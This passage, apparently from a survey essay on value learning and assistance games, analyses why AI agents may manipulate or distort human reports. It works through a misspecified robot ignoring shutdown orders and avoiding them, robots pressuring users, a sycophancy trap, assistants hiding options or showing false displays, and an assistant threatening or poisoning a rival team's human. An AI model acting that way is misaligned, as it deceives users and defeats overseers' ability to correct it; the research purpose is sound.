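One reason is that people taught inconsistently. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants who had been asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the full result, so people must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways.

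### Robots that disobey because their model is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had described the problem of undue distrust earlier, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They studied a robot that treats each order as evidence about what its owner wants and then does what it thinks best. If the owner sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, this robot serves the owner better than one that always obeys. But in simulations, a robot whose model left out some features that the owner cared about disobeyed too often, and the owner could be better off with a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it should have, which did much less harm.

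*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a single wrong sign can have the same effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. If the programmers type a plus instead of the minus, the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. It therefore prefers the risky action in either case, even though that action is really worth −50 when θ is 1.

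A shutdown order does not help. The robot assumes that people give the best order at least 99% of the time, and under its faulty reward function, shutting down is never best. It therefore treats the order as a rare mistake and carries on. More orders would not bring its beliefs closer to the truth, because the error is in a part of the model that it treats as fixed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in direct learning, where an agent that wrongly considers a correction uninformative will not learn from it.

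Carey then considered a robot that is hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The hard-coding worked until the robot had a route on which nobody could give the order, and a faulty robot took that route. This robot has an incentive to avoid a report even though it has only one model of the person. Christiano's dilemma does not cover it, because the dilemma assumes the agent decides for itself what a report is worth. This robot knows it will have to obey an order it considers mistaken, so it is in the same position as the robot that hid from its user at lunch.

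### A person who is always rational

In the 2016 exchange, Armstrong gave a different heroin example from Taylor's. His AI correctly predicts that a person will ask for more heroin after having it forced on them, and won't ask for it otherwise. The AI also assumes that people always act rationally on their preferences. A preference that fits both the prediction and the assumption is that the person dislikes heroin in general but likes it when someone has forced it on them. The preference could even depend on some trivial event that happens only when the AI uses force.

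Under the same assumptions, the delivery robot expects 60% of users to want home and 40% to want the office if it asks, but all of them to want home if it presses. Asking is worth 8.4, while pressing is worth 10 because the robot expects every pressed user to get what they want. It therefore presses, and real users get 6.

This breaks no Bayesian rule. The robot uses the same prior and likelihood model to forecast what the user will say and to interpret it, and its forecasts are correct. The user's preference is fixed before the robot acts and covers both situations. Conservation of expected evidence holds because the robot was already certain that the user would want home if pressed, so hearing "home" doesn't change its beliefs. Armstrong was right to insist that this differs from Taylor's reconstruction, which uses separate models for prediction and interpretation.

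The earlier proof that an agent gains nothing by distorting a report fails here for a different reason. The proof assumed that a delivery's value depends only on the user's preference and on where the parcel goes, u(θ, b). For this robot, the value also depends on whether it pressed the user, u(θ, a, b). The robot presses the user to create a situation where, according to its model, the user is easier to please, rather than to change its own beliefs.

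Christiano made an exception for models in which the agent's actions affect what people prefer, but doubted that anyone would build one. A model with a fixed preference for "home if pressed, office if asked" is effectively one of these. Designers who assume that people are rational and let preferences depend on the circumstances will build such a model unintentionally.

### Comparing one situation with another

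To prefer pressing the user over asking, the robot has to compare being pressed and getting a home delivery with being asked and getting the delivery of one's choice. The user's answers provide no information about that comparison. Similarly, someone who takes an umbrella when it rains shows that they prefer being dry to being wet in the rain, but not that they prefer a rainy day with an umbrella to a sunny day without one. Their choice therefore gives a robot that is good at supplying umbrellas no reason to make it rain.

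If every outcome in one situation becomes better or worse by the same amount, a rational person's choices in that situation stay the same. Suppose being pressed is worse for users by some amount *c*, wherever the parcel goes. A pressed user still says "home", and pressing is worth 10 − *c*. The robot should press when *c* is less than 1.6 and ask when it is more, but it cannot learn *c* from the answers of users it has asked or pressed. Its value for *c* comes from its prior, and a designer who has never thought about *c* will probably have set it to zero.

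Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related limit on what an observer can infer from watching someone who is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person will do well in the long run, it can in general infer only the person's preferred action in each state. With stronger assumptions about how people make mistakes, it can estimate the whole reward function. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how often the person visited each state, and most people have seldom been in the situations that an assistant might force on them.

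People sometimes choose which situation to be in. A user may turn back on seeing the robot in the corridor, and a person may fight off the needle. An AI that assumes people are rational has to treat such refusals as evidence that they would rather not be forced. Armstrong's argument is therefore strongest where the person never had a chance to refuse, or where the AI can explain the refusal by another unusual preference.

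Another of Armstrong's examples is weaker. He wrote that if people at gunpoint say they are happy, an AI that assumes they are rational would conclude that they enjoy being threatened. But a rational person would lie to avoid being shot, so the AI would reach that conclusion only if it also assumed that people are always sincere.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

Even watching people for a long time may not reveal these errors, as Mindermann and Armstrong explain. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

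Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that the simplest explanations of a person are absurd. One is that the person wants exactly what they do at every moment, another is that they want the reverse and always choose the worst option, and a third is that they act without wanting anything. Even if the observer finds the right explanation, reversing both the person's wants and the way they act on them gives another that is about equally simple and predicts the same behaviour.

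A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to include many details about bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the reason for this difference and its size. An observer that favors simpler explanations would prefer the assumption that people want whatever they do, which led the delivery robot to value pressing at 10.

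An appendix to the paper applies this to an agent that can override people, for example by drugging them. The agent either leaves the person alone or makes them pursue a goal it has chosen. Two explanations predict the same behaviour. The first is that the person is rational throughout and has a "twisted" preference, which matches the agent's chosen goal whenever the agent intervenes. The second is that the person's preference never changed and the agent overrode it.

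Most people would consider the twisted preference very unlikely. If the delivery robot gives it a probability ε, pressing is worth 10ε + 6(1 − ε), which exceeds 8.4 only when ε is above 0.6, so a small ε gives the robot no reason to press. The risk is greater for an agent that can choose the new goal, because it can look for one so easy to satisfy that even a small ε makes overriding worthwhile. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this problem to Pascal's wager. They add that if the person is not fully rational, this agent always gains by overriding them, if only to make them pursue their own preference more efficiently.

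Bias can also be impossible to distinguish from a difference in circumstances. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose two cafés are good on 80% and 40% of visits, but the user notices only half of the good visits. This user chooses in exactly the same pattern as an unbiased user whose cafés are good on 40% and 20% of visits. Biechy and colleagues prove that no observer can do better than guessing which user it is watching, however long it watches.

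Active tests can sometimes reveal a user's bias. If the observer makes one option fail several times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it because they discount bad results from an option they already trust. But this test would not distinguish the café user from an unbiased user, because both recognize every bad visit as bad.

To separate preference from bias, designers therefore need assumptions that do not come from watching behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* and point out that people must already share some, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

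Another approach is to study people whose wants the designers already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work of this kind, including a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they did not want to hit obstacles. The delivery robot's designers could pay volunteers for every parcel that reached the office, and then pressure them. If the volunteers said "home" anyway, the designers would know that pressure distorts answers. They would still have to assume that the payment determined what the volunteers wanted, and that ordinary users give in to pressure in the same way.

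### When the forecasts fail

A wrong model will sometimes make predictions that turn out to be false. What a Bayesian robot learns from them depends on which parts of the model it can revise. Suppose that the trusting robot has asked 100 users, of whom 60 said "home", and has pressed another 100, all of whom said "home". It had expected about 60 in each group. Three robots with the same record but different freedom to revise their models reach different conclusions:

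| What the robot can revise | What it concludes | Value of asking | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of pressure on answers | Pressure sways everyone who wants the office | 8.4 | 6 |
| The share of users who want home | 80% of users want home | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| What users want in each situation | Everyone wants home when pressed | 8.4 | 10 |

Only the robot that can revise the effect of pressure learns the truth. The robot that revises the share of home-wanting users still has no reason to steer, but it now expects 8 from staying away, so it will give up at most 1.2 for an answer instead of 2.4. The robot that revises what users want in each situation ends up with correct forecasts and a motive to press. It was harmlessly trusting at first, but learning from its mistakes turned it into Armstrong's rational-human case. Christiano's dilemma described it correctly only until it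 had accumulated a record.

An agent's own behaviour can also hide the error. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent that can be either sycophantic or honest and that learns a single number, θ, from its rewards. In effect, the agent assumes that sycophancy is rewarded with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ. Suppose people actually reward sycophancy 70% of the time and honesty 80% of the time. An agent that is always sycophantic settles on θ = 0.7, concludes that honesty would be rewarded only 30% of the time, and never changes. An agent that is always honest settles on θ = 0.2 and stays honest. Each agent's rewards match its forecast for the action it keeps taking, so they don't reveal the error.

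If people rewarded each action only 30% of the time, whichever one the agent was taking would seem like the wrong choice. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies both patterns in a firm that sets prices by trial and error. When the data confirm whichever model the firm acts on, the model it adopts depends on chance and early history. The firm switches between models forever if each model's preferred price produces data that refute that model.

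Improving a model's predictions of a person's actions does not always improve its inferences about their preferences. Milli and Dragan construct an example with two possible preferences and nine observed actions, in which one model fits the actions four times better than another but is worse at inferring the person's preferences. The better-fitting model matches the observed frequencies exactly, but the observer's prior gives the two preferences equal probability when one is twice as common as the other. The worse-fitting model's error happens to compensate for the wrong prior, so correcting only that error makes the inferences worse.

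Partly correcting the agent's model of the person can still help. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to counter cognitive bias in people's feedback by adjusting how rational the learning system assumes them to be. This improved the learned reward even when bias was detected imperfectly, though the paper warns that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly say risks paternalism. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant with each of eight models of human players, then tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with models of rational or nearly rational players did worst, and those trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players did best.

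*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews attempts to learn such models from data. One attempt fitted the model of behaviour first and the reward afterwards, and ran into significant practical difficulties. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies changing the people instead of the model. Teaching participants about a particular preference model made their answers fit it better.

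None of this helps if nobody notices the failure. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators did not notice that their stated preferences had been reversed. Reward models trained on the altered answers learned the errors, but standard quality measures did not visibly change.

Milli and colleagues proposed having the robot test its own model. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order and records how often its model, given that order alone, would have led it to do the same. If the model's choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this protected owners from robots whose models were missing features and did no harm when the model was sound. Carey cautions that a system protected against only some kinds of error will remain incorrigible when it has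 other kinds.

The fallback is also less safe for a robot that can influence its orders. In the simulations, the owner gave an order at every step regardless of what the robot did. A delivery robot that can choose between asking and pressing, and knows it will obey the next answer, is close to a report-defined agent. It can avoid the incentive to press only if it keeps judging the result by what the user wanted, which requires the model it has just found to be unreliable.

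## What a correct model does not remove: the incentive to get more informative reports

A delivery robot with a correct model of its user still has a reason to influence what the user says, because it gains from informative answers, though not from convenient ones. It could get informative answers in ways that most people would object to.

### Questioning by force

Everitt and colleagues argue that a direct learner only has an incentive to make reports more informative, but they warn that this incentive can cause problems too. They give the example of an agent that "forcefully interrogates the user" to learn more about their preferences. They similarly warn that an agent with one of Armstrong's uninfluenceable processes cannot steer what it learns but may speed up its learning by undesirable means.

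So far, pressure has made the delivery robot's evidence worse. Suppose instead that a busy user answers a polite question without thinking, and is right eight times in ten. If the robot corners the user and keeps asking for ten minutes, the user thinks it over and always gives the right answer. A robot that asks politely and obeys expects 0.8 × 8.4 = 6.72. A robot that corners the user and obeys expects 8.4, so it will corner the user whenever doing so loses less than 1.68. This is not manipulation in the narrow sense, because the robot isn't steering the user toward a particular answer, but the user may still object to being cornered.

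The robot's next move depends on whether it counts the user's discomfort. If the user loses *c* points by being cornered and the robot's reward includes that loss, the robot corners the user only when *c* is below 1.68, which is when the user gains overall by their own measure. In an assistance game, the reward is the human's, so it should include *c*. The warning therefore applies mainly to robots whose designers forgot to include *c*, and those robots don't have a fully correct model of what people want. Even so, some people would refuse on principle to be cornered, however much they stood to gain.

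Christiano proposes letting the robot learn what people think of its methods, which might allow it to detect such objections. In his Arbital essay, he notes that what the robot learned would act more like a robust instruction than a human value in the strict sense, since the user has no fundamental interest in how the robot works.

Wanting better information is often harmless. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) describe a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It cannot observe the person's physical activity, so it relies on a fitness tracker's step count. The system would gain if the person exercised more, because exercise improves fitness directly. The paper calls this an incentive for direct control. The system would also gain from a tracker firmware upgrade, but only because a more accurate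 step count leads to better advice. This is an incentive for information. The system would gain nothing from a better estimate of walking distance based on the same step count, because the count already contains all the information the estimate could provide.

The classification explains why an agent wants to influence something but doesn't limit how it does so. An incentive to upgrade the firmware and an incentive to corner the user both count as incentives for information.

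### Hiding things from someone who shares the goal

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the human and the assistant share a reward function but each sees only part of the world. Early work on assistance games let both players see everything. In the newer setting, the assistant may also be able to change what the human sees. This affects reports because people base their choices on what they see, and the assistant learns from those choices.

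An action is *observation-interfering* if another action available to the assistant would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward, but given the human a more informative observation. "More informative" has Blackwell's meaning, so the interfering action leaves the human with a garbling of what they would otherwise have seen. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form probabilities that aren't systematically wrong, although interference makes that human less certain.

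In some games, a perfectly helpful assistant never interferes, as one might expect. Suppose an assistant tries to install a program on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation has an even chance of success. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the program is there and loses 2 if it is not, or do nothing and earn 0. Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so the human does nothing. If the assistant first turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success, and the average is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log may show that its installation failed.

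Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations determine everything the assistant observes, then at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference. The proof reuses the garbling argument, with the human doing the garbling.

The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with the user's other software. The list shows which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible. It cannot send a message, but it can remove entries from the list. The user earns 1 for installing a version that is available and compatible. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user with the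 full list succeeds one time in four. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, the user always succeeds by picking a version on the list. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant interferes.

This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never hurts, because the shortened list also carries information. A user who doesn't know why entries are missing only loses information when they are removed, but one who knows the assistant's policy can learn from the same list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense. In their example, a reading is a random number between −20 and 0 in cold weather and between 0 and 40 in warm weather. If an assistant with better information overwrites each reading with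 its own estimate of the temperature, it destroys the genuine readings, but a human who knows it does this ends up better informed.

The same is true in the other direction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game showed that what a robot can infer from a human's action depends on the human's entire policy.

The theorem about whole policies is reassuring only if people know the policy. Someone who doesn't know that the assistant filters the list cannot tell helpful filtering from self-serving filtering, and neither can an inspector who looks at one removal at a time. A simpler remedy is to let the assistant send the human messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that if these messages are unlimited and free, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. They doubt that this is enough in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Those concerns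 are fair for complicated advice, but in their example a label saying "incompatible" beside each unsuitable version would be enough.

The human and the AI can also both have private information. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), only the human knows the reward, and only the AI knows a certain fact about its own observations. When the human corrects the AI, the correction depends on what the human believes at that moment about the AI's hidden information. Corrections are a kind of report, so an AI that can change this belief can influence what the human reports.

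### A false choice that reveals a preference

In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, the assistant shows the user something untrue. The user has to pick one of two computers for a job. Some computers are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPU machines have either AMD or Intel chips. The user cares a lot about GPU or CPU and a little about AMD or Intel, but the assistant knows neither preference. The assistant will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for the user.

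Suppose both computers on offer are CPU machines. If the assistant shows them as they are, the user's choice reveals which brand of chip they prefer, but not the more important preference between CPU and GPU machines. The assistant can learn that more important preference by making one of the computers look like a GPU machine before the user chooses.

In the paper's example, a correct pick by the user is worth 1, and a correct later choice by the assistant is worth 10. If all preferences are equally likely, the honest display yields 1 now and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. With the false display, the user picks the right brand of chip only by chance, which yields an average of 0.5 now, but the assistant's later choice yields 10, for a total of 10.5.

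The assistant has no private information here, so the earlier theorem guarantees an optimal pair of policies without interference. In that pair, however, the user ignores the brands and uses the choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "I like GPUs" and the second to mean "I like CPUs". Nobody would do this without prior agreement. Emmons and colleagues therefore consider users who *act naively*: when their choice cannot change the state of the world, they choose whatever gives the highest immediate reward. The assistant's best response to such a user is to show the false display, which counts as interference at both the action and policy levels.

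The incentive disappears if the user and the assistant can exchange messages freely. Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant with many decisions to make would tire its user with questions. Their example gives that reply little support, because one question about GPUs and CPUs would settle every later decision of the same kind. Asking would give the assistant a payoff of 11 minus the burden of the question on the user, so it should use the false display only if that burden exceeds 0.5, half the value of getting the right chip.

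The false display does not favour either answer, and it makes the user's report more accurate, so it is not manipulation under the narrow definition. It would probably count as manipulation under broader definitions based on whether influence is covert or bypasses a person's reasoning. People could reasonably object to an assistant that invents options to watch them choose, even if it later chose well for them.

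### A short summary for a user who makes mistakes

Both examples so far involve private knowledge or a missing channel for messages. Human error can create an incentive to interfere even when neither side has private information to share. Suppose a user has to run a command with one of two settings. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show either the full manual page, which gives the right setting and its value, or a short summary, which gives only the right setting. After reading the summary, the user values the right setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

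A perfectly rational user would choose correctly with either document and average 4. Emmons and colleagues assume instead that the user is *Boltzmann-rational*, the common model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the right setting is worth *x*, the user chooses it with probability

exp(βx) ÷ (exp(βx) + 1)

where β measures how reliable the user is. At β = 1, a user who has read the summary chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and averages 4 × 0.982 = 3.93. A user who has read the full page almost never goes wrong when the right setting is worth 7, but chooses correctly only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1. The average is ½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 = 3.86, so the assistant should hide the full page.

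The advantage is small, and it reverses for less reliable users:

| β | After the summary | After the full page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

The two documents are equally good at a β of about 0.77. Below that, the user does better with the full page, because knowing that 7 points are at stake helps prevent large losses. Emmons and colleagues prove that a sufficiently unreliable Boltzmann user never does worse with more information. A sufficiently reliable user does better without the extra information if it reveals only how much better the best option is, not which option is best. They also prove that, for every positive β, there is some game in which the best assistant has to interfere.

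Their intuitive explanation is that people are more likely to misread a long and complicated page, but the length of the page plays no part in the calculation. In the model, the user makes more mistakes after reading the full page because it sometimes reveals that little is at stake, and a Boltzmann user chooses less reliably when the stakes are small. Long manuals may well confuse people, and summaries often help, but this model is not evidence for either claim.

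### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues used a simulated shopping game to measure what an assistant gains and loses by hiding products from a person. Each of the five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person can see only the first quality of a product. The assistant sees the second quality of some products, and hides a fixed number of products, from none to four. The person then picks from the rest by the first quality, with Boltzmann errors. The assistant's best strategy is to hide the products whose second quality it expects to be lowest, counting that quality as 0.5 when it cannot see it. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

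They first let the assistant see two of the five qualities and varied the person's reliability. When the person chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left the choice to the assistant even though it knew less than the person did. As the person became more reliable, hiding so many products wasted more of what the person knew. In the manual page example, however, the less reliable user needed to see more, so it isn't generally true that less reliable people should see less.

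The researchers then varied how many qualities the assistant could see. When it saw none, each extra hidden product lowered the score, consistent with the theorem about private information. As it saw more qualities, the number of hidden products that gave the highest score rose, up to a point.

The simplest case needs no simulation. If the person always picks the best visible quality, the average scores are:

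| Products hidden | Assistant sees no qualities | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

An assistant that sees everything should hide two or three products, which raises the score from 1.33 to 1.42. If it could tell the shopper the other five qualities, the score would be about 1.48, so hiding products achieves a little over half the gain that telling would. The simulation does not account for the possibility that a real shopper might wonder why products are missing, and the study involved no human participants.

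### Reports that train someone else's assistant

The argument for direct learning assumes that reports are private to the agent that receives them, which is false when another machine can hear them. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a game between team M (for manipulator) and team T (for target). Each team has a human and an assistant that must learn what its human wants, and every player can hear both humans.

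The teams want to make two types of vaccine. If a human gives type one a weight of θ, between 0 and 1, that team's score is

θ × N₁ + (1 − θ) × N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type produced. The humans say which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. But M's assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. T's human does best to give in and not report truthfully, which changes what T's assistant learns and therefore what it makes. In Ward's forum post of the same title (2022), M's assistant poisons T's human instead, so that T's assistant gets no feedback at all.

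M's assistant could do this even with a perfect model of both humans. Conservation of expected evidence holds for the assistant's own beliefs, but its aim is to change another machine's beliefs, so it has an incentive for direct control rather than for information. The proof that a Bayesian agent has no reason to distort reports therefore applies only to assistants that use people's reports for learning and nothing else.

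Ward defines a manipulation incentive as a reason to influence someone's action in a way that leaves that person worse off, and a cooperation incentive as a reason to influence it in a way that leaves them better off. By these definitions, removing incompatible versions from a list is cooperation, and the threat to T's human is manipulation. The threat is also manipulation under the narrow definition used so far, because M's assistant moves the report towards whatever suits its own team, regardless of what T's human wants.

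The proposed remedy is a *shared-value prior*, an assumption built into each assistant that all the humans want similar things. In the game, this means the two humans' weights are assumed to differ by less than some small number ε. M's assistant can then learn about M's human from T's human, so it has a reason to listen to T's human.

The paper says an ε of 1/18 is small enough, which follows from the payoffs. Making 90 of type one scores 90θ and making 50 of each scores 50, so for a human who prefers type one, the even split is better only if θ is below 5/9. Suppose M's human prefers type one and T's human truthfully says "type two". Then T's θ is below 1/2, so M's must be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9. From the disagreement, M's assistant can infer that its human is nearly indifferent and that it should make 50 of each. It could not have inferred this from a frightened answer.

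The reward for listening is modest. When M's weight is between 1/2 and 5/9, making 90 of type one scores between 45 and 50, so the honest report gains M at most 5 points. Ward and colleagues accept that influencing a person may be worth more than listening to them. They add that the humans may not want similar things, and that a threat can itself be informative, since whether a person gives in reveals something about what they want. M's assistant might also treat T's human as an "information pump" and interrogate them. The remedy for threats would then have created the incentive that worried Everitt and colleagues.

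Rohin Shah objected, in a comment on Ward's post, that the protection is temporary at best. Once M's assistant has learned all it can about its own human, it no longer needs honest reports and can start manipulating. A truthful answer is worth less to the delivery robot as it grows more certain, falling from 2.4 points when it gives home a probability of 0.6 to 0.3 points at 0.95. Ward agreed that this was a problem and was not sure that he endorsed the shared-value prior. He suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling preferences as changing over time or with the context. He also thought that agents in a world with many competing parties would probably have incentives to manipulate one another, and that this was hard to prevent.

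Manipulation of this kind harms learning more widely. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and its choice does not depend on what the person wants, nobody can learn anything about the person's preferences from their behaviour. He remarks that this holds even if the manipulator does not act, as long as observers don't know whether it has. The second claim is too strong for a Bayesian observer, who would give a suspect report less weight but not ignore it. If the delivery robot thought there was an even chance that someone had forced its user to say "home", hearing the word would raise its belief in home from 0.6 to 0.75 instead of to 1.

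### Influence that makes reports more accurate

An incentive to get better reports can also lead to better questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the study mentioned earlier that changed the people instead of the model, tested whether better questions improve reports. Participants compared pairs of short paths taken by a vehicle in a delivery game. The researchers knew what the answers ought to reveal because they had taught participants the game's scoring rules.

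A learning system has to assume something about how people make such comparisons. One common assumption is that they prefer the path with the higher *partial return*, the total reward collected along it. Another is that they prefer the path with the lower *regret*, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it also has regret because buying the ticket was a bad decision.

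The researchers tried three ways of getting people to compare paths by either partial return or regret. They showed groups of about 40 people each path's value on one of these measures. They trained groups of ten to calculate one of them. With groups of nine, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Showing the numbers and training people both shifted answers significantly towards the intended measure. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, which was significant only for partial return. In most comparisons, reward functions learned from these groups' answers produced near-optimal play more often than those learned from ordinary answers.

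In the notation used earlier, the wording of a question is part of the action *a* in the likelihood model p(r | θ, a). An agent with a correct model would choose the wording that reveals most about θ, whichever answer it leads to. The participants' aims stayed the same and the questions were open, so it is hard to see anything wrong with influencing their answers this way. The influence does not always go in the direction its designers intend. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers wrote a question to favour a third assumption, under which people also consider where a path leaves the vehicle, but it shifted the answers significantly towards regret.

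Answers that fit the learner's assumption better are not always more informative. Participants trained to use partial return gave answers that matched that assumption much more closely than the control group's, yet the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem, in which several reward functions explain the same answers. An agent that judged its questions by how well the answers fitted its model would have counted this training as a success.

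## Whether preferences are settled before the agent acts

In most versions of the delivery example so far, pressure has changed what the user says but not what the user wants. Christiano's second exception, which he named in the comments under Armstrong's 2016 post, concerns models in which the agent can change the preference itself. Suppose the robot's insistence changes people's minds. A user who wanted the item at the office now wants it at home, says so sincerely, and is pleased to find it there. The robot understands all of this correctly.

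What the robot gains by pressing then depends on which moment's preference its designers tell it to satisfy:

| Robot's first action | Scored by what the user wants at delivery | Scored by what the user wanted at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Press | 10 | 6 |
| Stay away | 6 | 6 |

If insistence converts only a fraction *s* of the users who wanted the office, pressing is worth 8.4 + 1.6*s* by the first measure and 8.4 − 2.4*s* by the second. These formulas also described the report-defined robot and the Bayesian robot, respectively. But the report-defined robot scored 10 while its user got 6, whereas a converted user here would agree that the delivery was worth 10.

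The earlier proof breaks at a single point. When θ was fixed, the robot weighted each possible preference by P(θ), which its policy could not affect. If θ now means what the user wants at delivery, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(θ | π) × Σ P(h | θ, π) × u(θ, h)

The weights P(θ | π) depend on the policy, so the robot can gain by making the preference that is easier to satisfy more likely. A better model of influence makes these weights more accurate, but they still depend on π. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't remove the incentive either, just as it didn't for the robot that assumed its user was always rational, although that robot was wrong about its user and this one really has changed what the user wants.

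### Whether there is a fact to learn

Christiano doubted that anyone would specify a model of this kind. In another exchange with Armstrong, Taylor sketched an optimist and a pessimist about value learning to explain why a designer might have to. Her optimist, based on researchers such as Stuart Russell and Hadfield-Menell, holds that a learning process should treat a person's true values as a fact that the initial state of the world determines. Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games do this. The optimist sees no reason to consider processes that don't, because they encourage manipulation.

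Her pessimist replies that people's ultimate values do not exist yet, because people construct them by reflecting over time. A model that assumes those values cause present behaviour is therefore false and will learn the wrong values. On this view, designers have to treat value learning as interpretation and find some other protection against manipulation. Armstrong answered that assistance games are free of bias in principle but not in practice, for reasons much like the pessimist's.

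Taylor thought the answer depended on the kind of value. *Narrow* values concern things like whether someone is having a nice time or controls their AI systems. Many of these probably exist before the agent acts, and inverse reinforcement learning should be able to recover them. *Ambitious* values concern how the universe should go in the long run, and people probably don't yet hold them in enough detail to act on. Where someone wants a parcel delivered is a very narrow preference, so it has been easy to treat θ as settled in the delivery example.

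Another commenter objected that ultimate values exist from the start, because they are implicit in the algorithm that a person's brain runs. The commenter accepted that observers could interpret that algorithm in conflicting ways, but thought some interpretations were more natural than others. The commenter also asked why anyone would care about the outcome of a long reflection unless they already valued it, if values appeared only at the end. Taylor agreed that the brain's algorithm comes before behaviour, but denied that ambitious values do. She thought the algorithm produces behaviour and, through reflection, ambitious values, but that those values don't produce the behaviour. She counted caring about the reflection as a narrow value.

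Taylor's picture weakens the Bayesian case less than it might seem to. A report can be evidence about θ without θ causing it, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain because low pressure causes both. The picture does count against the usual likelihood models, in which people act as they do because of their values. But the no-incentive result also requires that the agent's actions not affect θ. That holds if θ means the conclusion that the person's present algorithm would reach by a procedure the designers have specified, but not if θ means whatever the person eventually concludes, because an agent that talks to someone for years will influence that conclusion.

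Specifying the procedure is difficult. Armstrong, who was working on hypothetical definitions of this sort, remarked that narrow values are the same under many hypothetical conditions, while ambitious values depend heavily on the details. Designers would therefore determine much of the result for ambitious values by choosing those details. Taylor added that the only plausible way to learn ambitious values is through a reflection process that people trust, and that people who had such a process could use it directly to decide what the AI should do.

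Commenters on Armstrong's 2016 post had already discussed ways around the problem. One, who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning, said its algorithms are meant for people's shorter-term, instrumental preferences, not human values in full. Another, Wei Dai, suggested that people and AI systems together might preserve humanity's ability to discover its values eventually, though he thought this no easier than building an AI that does moral philosophy correctly. Christiano took Russell's view to be that an agent should learn how people want to deliberate and then carry out that deliberation, instead of directly learning their views on topics such as population ethics. Preferences about how to deliberate may well exist at the start, but an agent that could change them would still have a reason to do so unless its designers specified whose preferences count and at what time.

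### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues state the timing problem in general terms. The standard model of an agent acting over time, a *Markov decision process*, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Their *dynamic-reward* version has a family of reward functions, R_θ, with one for each state of mind θ that the person might be in. Here θ covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs and emotions. The rule

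T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

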